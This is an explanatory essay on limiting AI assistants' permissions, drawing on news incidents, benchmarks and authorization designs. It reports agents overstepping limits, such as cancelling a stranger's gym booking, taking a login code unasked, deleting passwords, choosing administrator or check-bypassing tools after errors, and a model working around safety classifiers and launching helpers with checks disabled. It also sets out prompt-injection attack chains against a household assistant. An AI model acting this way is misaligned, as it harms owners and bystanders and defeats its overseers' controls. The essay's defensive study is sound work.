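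The household assistant has all three properties, since it reads strangers' emails, has access to a private mailbox and can place orders. The owner could split the work between two sessions. One reads the mail and returns only the date and time of the plumber's appointment, in a fixed format that cannot contain instructions. The other orders the groceries without access to the mail. This works only if ordinary software enforces the format, because a free-text summary could carry the attacker's instructions from one session into the other.

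The rule is easy to remember but incomplete. Soon after it appeared, the programmer Simon Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. One example is an agent that reads strangers' messages and can cancel restaurant bookings.

An assistant that can access private data and send messages can expose that data even without an attacker. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* describes how Shane Mac, a startup chief executive, gave one agent read-only access to his bank accounts and linked a separate agent to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. His checking and savings balances ended up in a team chat. Mac said the agent had handled an ambiguous instruction badly, and Mint reports that it confused chat groups with similar names. The read-only restriction limited what the agent could do to the bank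 accounts but not where the information could go.

Mac had thought his personal and work setups were separate. When agents can pass information or requests to each other, the owner should calculate their effective authority as if they were one agent. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that a second agent that can, on its own, do everything the first can adds another possible point of failure. It makes the system safer only where an action needs both agents.

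### A login code and a gym class

In September 2026 the Instinct agent, a personal assistant that people reach by text message, took a login code for the events site Luma from a user's mailbox without asking, according to Business Insider. The user had presumably connected the mailbox for some other purpose and hadn't thought of it as permission to sign in to websites.

An assistant that can read the household's mailbox can take the code for its lock account, which is the first step toward opening the front door. It can get the code for an events account the same way, though that account matters much less. *How to Detect Instinct's AI Agent*, published by Fingerprint, which sells bot-detection software, describes Instinct texting its user to ask for a code when a site requires one. The user can decline to send the code, so the request works as an approval step, but it protects the user only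 if the code goes somewhere the assistant can't read.

On August 10, 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a Melbourne man named Andrew had asked his assistant to book a popular morning gym class. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. The assistant booked classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the assistant could move him up. According to Business Today, it cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list, which Andrew had not asked for, and could not restore it.

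Accounts differ on where this left Andrew. Business Today reports that he moved from fourth to third, consistent with the removal of one person ahead of him. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* says the assistant took the first place for him. Both say the cause was that the gym's booking software didn't check whether the person cancelling a reservation was the one who had made it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the case Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, while IBTimes UK notes that no Australian regulator or police force has publicly called it an attack.

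The gym's server was itself a confused deputy, because it used its authority over every reservation on behalf of someone who had rights over only one.

Andrew's permission settings could hardly have prevented this. A sensible permission would have let the assistant make and cancel bookings at this gym, which includes the cancellation it made. To block that request, an enforcement point on Andrew's side would have needed to know whose reservation it concerned, and the gym held that information. Calculating the assistant's effective authority beforehand would not have helped either, because nobody would have written down the rule that whoever can book a class can remove other members from the queue. An assistant can therefore cause harm through a service that fails to check authority, even when its owner has carefully limited what it does with the owner's accounts.

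Asking Andrew before each cancellation might have worked if the request had made clear that the place belonged to someone else. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, recommends human approval particularly where other users may be involved. It also advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but that would have helped less here because booking a gym class looks very low-risk.

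### Whether improbable chains matter

A natural objection is that these chains are far-fetched. To open the household's door, the assistant has to sign in to the lock maker's account, edit the entry list and send the unlock command, and none of these steps is related to restocking a kitchen. If each step had an independent one-in-twenty chance of happening by accident, all three would happen in about one of every 8,000 tasks, and the owner may reasonably consider other concerns more urgent.

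The arithmetic is right for accidents but fails when something chooses the steps for where they lead. An attacker who wants the door open will keep going after signing in to the lock account. If a planted email has taken control of the assistant and each of the three remaining steps works nine times out of ten, the whole chain succeeds about 73% of the time. The owner's risk then depends mostly on whether anyone tries and whether the email works, and extra steps add little protection.

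An agent pursuing its owner's goal can choose steps in the same way, even without an attacker. Andrew's assistant cancelled a stranger's place because doing so moved Andrew up the list. Axios groups the incident with other cases in which agents pushed past boundaries to reach a goal.

An agent that keeps retrying can also turn a small chance of getting past a control into a large one. Fingerprint, citing CNN, reports that Instinct contacted the restaurant-booking service Resy "hundreds of times every hour of the day" while trying to get a table for an investor, until Resy deactivated the investor's account, which it later reinstated. There is no suggestion that Instinct was trying to break anything. But suppose an agent tries a control 300 times an hour and each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past it. The agent has a 26% chance of success within an hour and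 a 99.9% chance within a day. If the path doesn't exist, every attempt fails, which is a strong reason to prefer removing a path to making each attempt less likely to succeed.

Dantuluri and Sundi consider a system well governed if an agent whose output an attacker completely controls still cannot exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, regardless of how likely such an attack is. This standard still allows for a useful assistant, because the owner can delegate as much as they like. It requires only that the assistant's effective authority be no larger than what the owner granted. The owner can then go through a short list of the powers they granted and ask whether they could live with a stranger using each one.

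Likelihood still matters for choosing what to fix first, and for harms that are small or easy to reverse. Hiding login codes adds a little work for the owner at every sign-in, so the owner might sensibly leave them visible if the only account within reach holds a library card. But a burglar may need the front door unlocked only once, and a burglary can't be undone. For permissions with consequences like that, the owner should ask whether an escalation path exists at all, rather than how likely it is to be used.

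## Whether assistants use only the privilege they need

An escalation path does no harm if the assistant never takes it. Defenders of broad permissions can therefore argue that narrow ones are unnecessary if the model is careful enough to choose the weakest tool that does the job and stay within its instructions. Narrow permissions also block legitimate actions that nobody thought to allow, and they make the assistant ask its owner more questions.

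Model makers have some evidence for this view. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which powered dots at their launch, never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorized transactions or take excessive access. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

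### Choosing between a weak tool and a strong one

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has a task and six tools, any of which can finish the task alone. Three tools have low privilege, and three have high privilege, for instance because they use administrator rights or skip validation. Two AI judges and then human reviewers checked that the low-privilege tools were sufficient, so a model that picks a high-privilege tool can't have needed it.

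In one scenario, a user asks an agent to enroll a student in a biology course. The agent tries the ordinary enrollment tool and gets an error message with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying, Qwen3-4B, a small model, switches to an administrative override tool that bypasses the enrollment rules. An assistant faces much the same choice when its owner gives it both an ordinary checkout and a way around card approval.

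Yang and colleagues injected these errors deliberately. The first call to each low-privilege tool failed for a temporary reason unrelated to privilege, and a second call worked. High-privilege tools worked immediately. Agents had five turns, and the over-privileged use rate is

*scenarios with a high-privilege call while a low-privilege tool was still untried* ÷ *all scenarios*.

Six of the eleven models exceeded 30%. Qwen3-8B was the worst at 64.9%. GPT-5.2 reached 9.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 2.6%.

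Failures made even the better models more likely to choose high-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Among the scenarios left at each stage, the chance of escalating rose from 0.9% to at least 2.4% and then at least 6.7%.

In most models, the most common over-privileged choices were taking administrator authority and bypassing safety checks, and the least common was usually widening an action to more people or resources. Qwen3-8B, for example, bypassed checks in 87.1% of the scenarios that tested this, but widened the scope in 37.4%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred most often by making a lasting change where a temporary one would do, in 16.5% and 6.6% of the relevant scenarios respectively. For Claude that is only 6 cases out of 91, but the same mistake in the household would leave the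 plumber with a working door code after Tuesday.

### Training, instructions and labels

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably reduce over-privileged use. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with AgentAlign, a method for teaching agents to refuse harmful requests. Both models refused far more harmful requests afterwards, but over-privileged use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Enrolling a student isn't a harmful request, so training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to use less privilege for that task.

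Telling models to prefer minimal permissions reduced unnecessary high-privilege calls, though less once tools started failing. Training them to use lower-privilege tools and retry after errors worked better. It reduced Qwen3-8B's unnecessary high-privilege calls with little loss of general ability, but the model still made them in 27.0% of scenarios.

Such training may also carry over poorly to new situations. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks of their own. The share of test runs it completed safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, but its over-privileged use rate on ToolPrivBench barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. Further training that included tasks styled after the benchmark lowered that rate to 38.1%. Tu and Tu recommend adding learned restraint to permission checks, not replacing them.

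A simpler remedy is to show the model how powerful each tool is. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions:

- no extra information;
- an instruction to follow least privilege;
- a label on each tool giving its privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10;
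- both the instruction and the labels;
- irrelevant labels in the same format, giving response times.

Privilege labels alone reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, from 38.4% to 19.1% for Qwen3.5-397B. Irrelevant labels did not reliably improve any model and raised DeepSeek-v3.2's rate by 12.1 points, so the benefit came from the information about privilege.

Part of this improvement comes only from agents escalating later. The over-privileged use rate excludes high-privilege calls made after the agent has tried all three weaker tools, even though each of those tools would have worked on a second attempt. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without help tried one weak tool and then escalated. With the labels, it tried all three before escalating to the same powerful tool. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool and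 succeeded.

This table shows the percentage of scenarios with each outcome, first with no extra information and then with both the instruction and the labels. "Completed safely" means the agent finished the task without using any high-privilege tool.

| Model | Over-privileged use | Any high-privilege use | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 → 2.9 | 77.2 → 39.3 | 18.8 → 51.1 |
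| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 → 0.9 | 62.9 → 51.3 | 3.9 → 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 → 1.7 | 87.3 → 57.0 | 5.5 → 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 → 0.0 | 16.0 → 2.4 | 50.9 → 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 → 0.9 | 7.9 → 3.3 | 11.9 → 20.0 |

The combination gave Qwen3.5-397B the largest gain in safe completion, but GPT-5.2 did slightly better with the instruction alone, at 68.9%. Claude's completion figures are low partly because it was cautious. It usually tried each weak tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. Many owners would be content with that for a failed grocery order.

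### When the broader tool is more convenient

Results are much worse, even for Claude, on *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark that tested ten models on email, online shopping and file management. The agents work through "skills", written guides to what an agent may do in a particular kind of task. The benchmark has 60 skills and 174 tools at five levels of privilege, from looking at information to bulk or administrative control. Models see descriptions of the skills and tools but not their privilege levels.

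For 600 requests, each model had to choose the least privileged skill sufficient for the task. For another 1,543, it received a skill and its full guide, and had to choose tools that stayed within that skill. A model failed if it chose too much privilege or gave no usable answer. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% to 52.7% for choosing skills and from 45.2% to 66.6% for choosing tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 56.8% of the tool requests.

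Claude Opus 4.7 failed to choose a suitable skill in 3.3% of cases when the request made the necessary authority fairly explicit, but in 77.3% when the wording suggested a broader scope than the task needed. Failure rates for choosing tools were also high, from 75.0% to 97.8%, when a broader tool required fewer details. For example, a model asked to check for unread email used a summary of the whole mailbox, which needed no further details, although its skill called for counting messages in a named folder.

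The overall failure rates call for caution, partly because Li and colleagues count any tool outside the minimum set as over-privileged, so an unnecessary but harmless lookup counts the same as a bulk deletion. In the shopping tasks, none of the ten models chose exactly the right tools more than 2.2% of the time. With capable models all scoring this low, the answer key may be stricter than a sensible shopper would be, although two reviewers agreed on 193 of the 200 answers they checked. The differences in results between wordings are more useful to an owner than the overall rates.

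Ranking tools on a single scale also misses cases where no option is the narrowest in every respect. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that about 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, an interface to Microsoft services, have no single least-privileged option. The same problem arises in the household when the owner could either give the plumber a code that works repeatedly between 2 and 4 pm or let the assistant unlock the door once at any time. The code is more limited in time but allows more entries.

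### From simulated tools to a shop and a lock

None of these tests used an owner's money or front door, so they show how models choose between tools, not how often a household would suffer a loss. ToolPrivBench's business category, which includes online shopping, has 76 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made over-privileged choices in none of them, and GPT-5.2 made them in 9.2%. In the 56 scenarios of the infrastructure category, which includes connected devices, the rates were 7.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14.3% for GPT-5.2. Both categories also contain plenty of office and server work, so these rates are rough guides at best.

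Real shops also fail less often than the simulated tools did. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the failures, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with an over-privileged use rate of 56.6% with failures. The results are therefore most relevant to cases where a payment times out or a lock stops responding.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) extends least privilege beyond the choice of tool to the details of each action, such as the recipient and the amount. An assistant could pass a tool-choice test by using the ordinary grocery checkout and still order too much milk and send it to the wrong address.

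*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real use because its agents carried out actions in test environments. The tasks were harmless, such as tidying a folder, but some agents deleted the only copy of a set of passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent product it ran in. The lowest rates came from a product that asks before continuing.

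It also matters how clearly the user states the limits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped in scenarios that spelled out what the user had authorized. When Qu and colleagues removed that statement, the rate of overstepping rose to 17.1%. Users rarely list everything an assistant mustn't do, so a 0% rate on a test with explicit limits may not carry over to ordinary requests.

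The models in these studies are also older than those in current products. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), and the newest models in FORTIS are ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. None of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra, whose results in OpenAI's own tests suggest that newer assistants overstep less. Qwen3-8B's 64.9% would therefore be an unfair estimate for a dot.

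### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

Newer models may overstep very rarely. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use, occasionally by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

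Small risks add up over many outputs, as they do for an agent that keeps retrying. An assistant that produces 30 outputs a day produces 10,950 a year. If each output carries an independent 0.01% risk of an overstep, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁹⁵⁰, or about 67%. Most oversteps would probably be trivial. But if one in a thousand unlocked a door, assistants in a million households would wrongly unlock about 1,100 doors a year. The risk for a single owner would be roughly one in 900 a year, which some people might accept in return for convenience.

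The average rate of oversteps may not apply to a given owner, because oversteps cluster in particular situations, such as after a failed tool call or a vague request. A household with an unreliable lock would see more of them. Oversteps can also happen in many households at once if their assistants use the same model. For example, if the model responds badly to an error message from a popular lock, it may do so in thousands of homes when the lock maker's server goes down.

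Attackers also look for the rare cases in which they can make an assistant misuse its privileges. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt-injection attempts in an internal test, up from 96.23%. This is a big improvement, but about one attempt in 480 still succeeded, and attackers can easily send more emails.

An assistant's restraint can also change when the company replaces its model. OpenAI caught a lapse in restraint in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but an owner relying on restraint would still have to reassess it after every update. An assistant that has no way to unlock the door will still have none after its model is replaced.

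An owner can reasonably let a careful model choose between two brands of pasta, but door access and large payments need limits that apply even when the model chooses badly.

A model's restraint is still useful when such a limit is in place, because the limit's designers can't foresee every harmful use of an allowed action. In the gym case, a model that refused to cancel other people's bookings might have been the only safeguard left on the owner's side.

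Encouraging restraint can have very little downside. In Parkinson and colleagues' tests, the least-privilege instruction reduced GPT-5.2's use of high-privilege tools from 16.0% to 4.8% of scenarios and raised the share of tasks it completed from 66.9% to 73.7%.

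## Permission models that limit what an assistant can do

A limit that holds even when the model makes a bad choice has to come from the permissions and the software that checks them. Designs range from those that permit a type of operation across a whole account to those that determine, for a single request, which payment the assistant may make and for how much. The table lists five designs from loosest to tightest.

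| Design | Who writes the rule | What the check covers | When the assistant needs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed account scope | The service | The kind of operation | The owner accepts a wider scope |
| Task-bound permission | A person, or software that reads the task | The operation and the resource, until the task ends | Someone issues another permission |
| Capability with attenuation | Whoever makes the first grant; later holders can only narrow it | The operation, the destination and any added conditions | Only someone with wider authority can grant it |
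| Policy checked on every call | A model, under any fixed rules from the owner | The tool and the details of the call | The owner approves a wider policy |
| Policy derived from the request | A model that reads only the request and trusted data | The details of the call, sometimes to the exact amount | The assistant tries something else, or the owner approves the action |

### Fixed account scopes

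A scope is the permission that a service attaches to an OAuth token, such as "place orders" or "read mail". The service decides which scopes exist, and the owner can only accept or decline them. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scope names an operation but not its details. If an owner asks an assistant to transfer $100 to Bob, the bank can ask only whether the assistant may make transfers. It never learns that the owner wanted a single transfer of $100 to Bob.

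A scope that lets a household assistant place grocery orders covers the weekly shop, but it also covers an unusually large, expensive order sent to another address. Neither that scope nor the one for reading mail expires when the event it was needed for is over, such as a plumber's visit.

Finer scopes, such as "transfers up to $500", would narrow the permission, but Sharma and colleagues object that the number of scopes multiplies with every combination of amount, recipient and date. Some values also don't exist yet when the owner grants the permission, such as the payment amount when the task is to pay a quarter of a bank balance. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, can specify an exact amount and recipient, but the owner then has to authorize each call separately.

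These objections are stronger for banking than for groceries. A shop that offered a scope for "orders up to $150 to the saved address" would prevent most of the harm in the household example, even though the scope wouldn't match the task exactly.

### Permissions that end with the task

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured how much a narrower permission helps. The test used 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Five small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) read content containing a hidden instruction and then proposed an action. Hagverdiyev recorded that action and sent it unchanged to the service, first with a broad token and then with tokens limited to the operations and resources of the task. Because the action was the same each time, any difference in outcome came from the permission.

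The models chose an action outside the task 2,054 times. With the broad token, the service carried out 1,649 of those actions, or between 8.9% and 37.8% of decisions, depending on the model. With the task-bound tokens, it carried out none of them and didn't refuse any permitted requests. Requests took about 2 milliseconds with either kind of token, but sending each request to a separate policy program took 14 to 24 milliseconds.

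After a refusal, each model got one more turn. The weakest model continued safely in 54% of cases and the strongest in all cases, but the test didn't measure whether the models finished the task.

The zero is largely a result of the test's design, because Hagverdiyev supplied the correct permissions for every task. The test shows that correct, narrow permissions limit what a misled model can do, but not where those permissions would come from in a house where the owner types a new errand every day.

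Software could choose which permissions an assistant gets for each task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested models that read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions the task needs. The tasks came from a fictional company with six departments. A small specialized model granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks and left out a necessary one in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5 granted unnecessary permissions more often (42%) but left out necessary ones less often (11%).

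Noyan decided beforehand that a deployable system should leave out a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. None of the tested settings met both criteria.

Imperfect predictions still removed a lot of unneeded authority. Noyan weighted each permission by how dangerous it was. Compared with granting every permission, fixed limits for each department removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding the specialized model raised this to 84.4%. The second figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because it also counts necessary permissions that the model wrongly removed.

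For a household, even a perfect prediction of which permissions the assistant needs would be too coarse. It would include "open the front door", but that permission doesn't limit when the door can be opened, so someone would still have to add "Tuesday, 2 to 4 pm".

The system also has to check that permission hasn't expired at the moment the action takes effect. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes an agent that queues a trading order while it has permission, then has its trading limit reduced before the order is sent. Shajari's design numbers each version of the agent's authority, so the enforcement point can reject an order approved under version 41 if version 42 now applies. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker. The same problem could arise at home if an assistant schedules a grocery order on Monday for Wednesday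 and the owner cancels the task on Tuesday. Unless the shop checks the permission again, the food will still arrive.

### Capabilities that can only shrink

Assistants often pass part of a task to a helper agent, which rarely needs all of the assistant's permissions. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, notes that only the server that issues an OAuth token can narrow its permissions, so the holder cannot narrow them before passing the token on.

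A capability is a credential that contains its holder's permissions. Attenuation means passing on authority that recipients can narrow but never widen. The best-known design is the macaroon, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. A macaroon is a token with a list of conditions, called caveats, such as "amount at most $100". Any holder can add caveats but not remove them.

*Vouchsafe* (2026) describes macaroons as nested HMACs. An HMAC is a short fingerprint of a text that only someone with the right key can compute. The service starts with a secret key *K*, and each fingerprint then serves as the key for the next:

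*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, first caveat)

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, second caveat)

The holder passes on the identifier, the caveats and only the last fingerprint, *s*₂. The recipient can use *s*₂ to add a third caveat but can't recover *s*₁ from it, which it would need to remove the second caveat. When the service receives the token, it recomputes the chain from *K* and checks that every caveat holds.

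In an example from *CAPMAS* (2026), one agent limits a token to a company's projects and passes it to a second agent, which limits it to reading and passes it to a third. The third agent can use the token only to read that company's projects. Neither handover involves the issuer, whereas exchanging OAuth tokens takes a network request each time.

The household assistant could give a price-comparison helper its grocery token (a macaroon) with two caveats, "read prices only" and "until 6 pm today". A misleading product page could then make the helper report a wrong price but not place an order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains that a macaroon is a bearer credential, which works for whoever holds it. A thief could therefore use a copied macaroon, but only within the limits set by its caveats.

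Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, apply attenuation to agents that handle private data. Their monitor runs outside the model and keeps a table of grants. Each grant records:

- who holds it and for what purpose;
- which types of data the holder may move, by which operations and to which destinations;
- how many more times the holder may delegate;
- whether someone has revoked it.

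A helper's grant may not exceed its parent's on any of these points, and each new grant must allow fewer further delegations than the one above it. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant below it, so if the owner cancels the shopping, a helper that resumes an hour later can no longer order anything.

In the most realistic test, agents running a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, worked through 45 office workflows that contained planted instructions. Private data leaked in 38 of them without the monitor and in 9 with it. With the monitor running, the agents also completed all 45 workflows when there were no planted instructions. In a separate measurement, each check by the monitor took 1 to 2 microseconds.

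All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends could have stopped them. If the agent is allowed to send to a destination that outsiders can observe, such a monitor will let a secret through.

The proof starts with a harmless message that the monitor permits. If the secret replaces the message's text but the sender, purpose, declared data type, operation and destination stay the same, the monitor's inputs don't change, so it permits the new message too.

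The plumber's phone is one such destination for the household. The assistant is allowed to text the plumber to confirm the appointment. If a planted email gets it to add the alarm code, the message's sender, recipient and purpose are unchanged.

Stopping this requires checking content. Tran-Truong and colleagues also tried a filter that searched outgoing text for the secret. It stopped every leak but blocked four of five legitimate workflows, because those had to send private data too. A fixed template that holds only a date and a time would suit the plumber better, though it wouldn't cover a question about which tap is leaking.

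Attenuation also can't correct an initial grant that is too broad. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the initial grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded even though the monitor worked as designed.

### Policies checked on every call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write permissions as rules about tools and their arguments, meaning the details that the assistant fills in when it calls a tool. A policy for the household might read:

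- allow a grocery order if the total is at most $150 and the address is the owner's;
- allow a mail search for messages about the plumber;
- forbid any change to the assistant's settings.

Before each call, the enforcement point applies the forbidding rules, then the allowing ones, and blocks anything that matches neither.

Few owners would write such a policy for every errand, so in Progent a model drafts it from the owner's request, before the assistant has read any outside text. The model can propose changes as the assistant learns more. A solver, which is a program that decides logical statements, then compares the two versions. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

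*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

The model can narrow the assistant's permissions without asking, but any other change needs the owner's approval. Suppose the first policy lets the assistant text anyone in the owner's contacts. Once the assistant has found the plumber's appointment, the model can limit texts to the plumber's number. Adding permission to unlock the door would require approval.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, Progent cut the success rate of prompt injection from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of tasks completed. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues got these results while automatically approving every update that widened the policy, to imitate a careless owner. The initial policy without updates reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, and careful human review reduced it to zero. Only 6% of the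 proposed updates would have widened the policy, so a real owner would rarely have to review one.

The agent in these tests ran on GPT-4o, an older model. Claude Sonnet 4 is better defended, so it had less room to improve. Attacks on it succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because its guarantee depends on a correct and complete policy, and because hostile text in a tool result may cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver largely addresses the second problem if the owner reviews updates that widen the policy, but it cannot detect that the initial policy was too permissive.

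Progent also doesn't prevent manipulation that leads to actions the rules allow, such as a product page that persuades the assistant to choose its brand. Shi and colleagues removed two such tasks, both about hotels, from the benchmark. That is reasonable for a test of permissions, but an assistant that does its owner's shopping will encounter such pages often.

Another gap is that small permitted actions can add up. A cap of $150 per order permits twenty orders of $149, or $2,980 in total, if the enforcement point checks each call separately. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* names limits on accumulated actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in the field. A running total kept by the enforcement point is a simple fix for groceries, but the problem is harder when harm builds up across services that don't share records.

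### Policies derived from the request

Progent's model reads tool results when it updates a policy, but Conseca, a Google design presented in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), never shows outside text to the model that writes the rules. That model reads the request and some trusted data, such as the owner's contacts and the date, and attaches a written reason to each rule so that a person can check it. For a request to answer urgent work email, its rules allowed messages only from the user, only to company addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and they forbade deleting anything.

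Tsai and Bagdasarian ran 20 office tasks five times each. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. Some of the lost tasks failed because the policy blocked steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent couldn't find another way.

The security test was small, using one planted email with instructions to forward messages about security problems. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to follow any instructions in the urgent emails.

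PAuth, the design in *Beyond OAuth*, moves rule-writing to the services. The owner signs the text of the task, which goes to every service involved. A model at each service translates the text into code, and ordinary software extracts the one call that service should receive.

Sharma and colleagues give the example of an assistant paying a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if that balance is over $1,000. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, and calculates that a quarter of it is $300. Chase then allows a $300 transfer to Citi without asking the owner. If the assistant tries to send $301, or to send $300 to someone called John, Chase asks the owner first.

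The same mechanism can enforce a shopping budget. In another task, the agent had to buy the cheapest item under $80. The bank would pay only the exact cart total the shop had signed, and only after a signed price list showed the item was within budget.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing an amount or a recipient. PAuth held all 634 calls for the owner's approval. It let all 100 tasks through without requiring approval when the wording was complete, but only 71 with the original wording. Translating a task cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents, and each service involved has to do its own translation.

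The household request, "restock the kitchen", names no items or amounts, so the shop couldn't derive an exact order from it and would ask the owner. The assistant would do better to draw up a shopping list first and have the owner sign it.

PAuth also reduces privacy because each service receives the full text, so the grocery shop would learn that a plumber is coming on Tuesday between 2 and 4 pm. The owner can avoid this by making two separate requests, but has to think of it. PAuth also protects nothing at a service that hasn't adopted it, unless someone runs a trusted intermediary in front of that service.

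### Elastic least privilege

The designs so far allow or deny each request, or refer it to the owner. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes charging the agent by the minute for extra authority. In its example, a coding agent has to summarize the open issues in one project. The agent needs two read-only tools, but a common kind of GitHub token gives it about 40, including 16 that can write, for every project the user can access. A narrow token would suit that task but get in the way of the next one, which may need to change code.

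The proposal has five parts:

- The **baseline** is the authority that the agent always holds, at no cost.
- The **envelope**, which the owner sets, is the most it can obtain without a change of policy.
- The **ceiling** is a set of combinations that it may never hold, whatever it could pay.
- A **lease** is a time limit on each extra permission. The agent can also give the permission back early.
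- The **budget** pays for extra permissions while the agent holds them, and refills steadily.

The main limit is Meta's Rule of Two, which forbids a single session from combining all three of these properties: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change things or communicate externally. A property still counts after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it, because the agent may still retain what it read.

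The cost per minute is the permission's weight times a multiplier. The suggested weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or deciding who may do what. The multiplier is

*s* = 1/(1 − φ),

where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session holds, counting the new request. One of the three properties gives *s* = 1.5, and two give *s* = 3. With all three the cost would be infinite, so the system refuses the request before calculating a price.

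Suppose the household assistant is browsing the grocery shop, where outside sellers write the product pages. Its session has one property, untrusted input. The assistant then asks for permission to place orders, which has a weight of 3 and adds a second property, the power to change things outside. If the session handles no sensitive data, the permission uses 3 × 3 = 9 units per minute.

A lease lasts at most 60 minutes divided by its weight, so this one can last up to 20 minutes, which uses 180 units. An assistant that fills the basket first and holds the permission for four minutes uses 36. In the paper's example, the budget holds up to 600 units and gains 5 per minute. Permission to change the account's settings would use 27 units per minute and expire in under seven minutes.

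Each earlier request raises the price of a new permission by up to a quarter, and this surcharge halves every 30 minutes. An agent that made hundreds of requests an hour would soon be unable to afford any new permissions.

Under this scheme, a session that has read mail already holds two of the three properties, so it cannot place an order, whatever the price. Groceries have to be ordered in a separate session. The owner also has to keep mail out of the baseline, or no session could order groceries.

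Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the proposal in an experiment. Their figures come from a short simulation with parameters they chose for illustration. In the simulation, a coding agent receives a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The ceiling stops the agent from publishing the code, but the agent gains read access to eight private projects, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before the budget runs out.

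The eight projects illustrate a weakness that Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge. A budget limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but an agent can copy a file or unlock a door in seconds. They recommend either forbidding irreversible actions in the ceiling or requiring approval every time.

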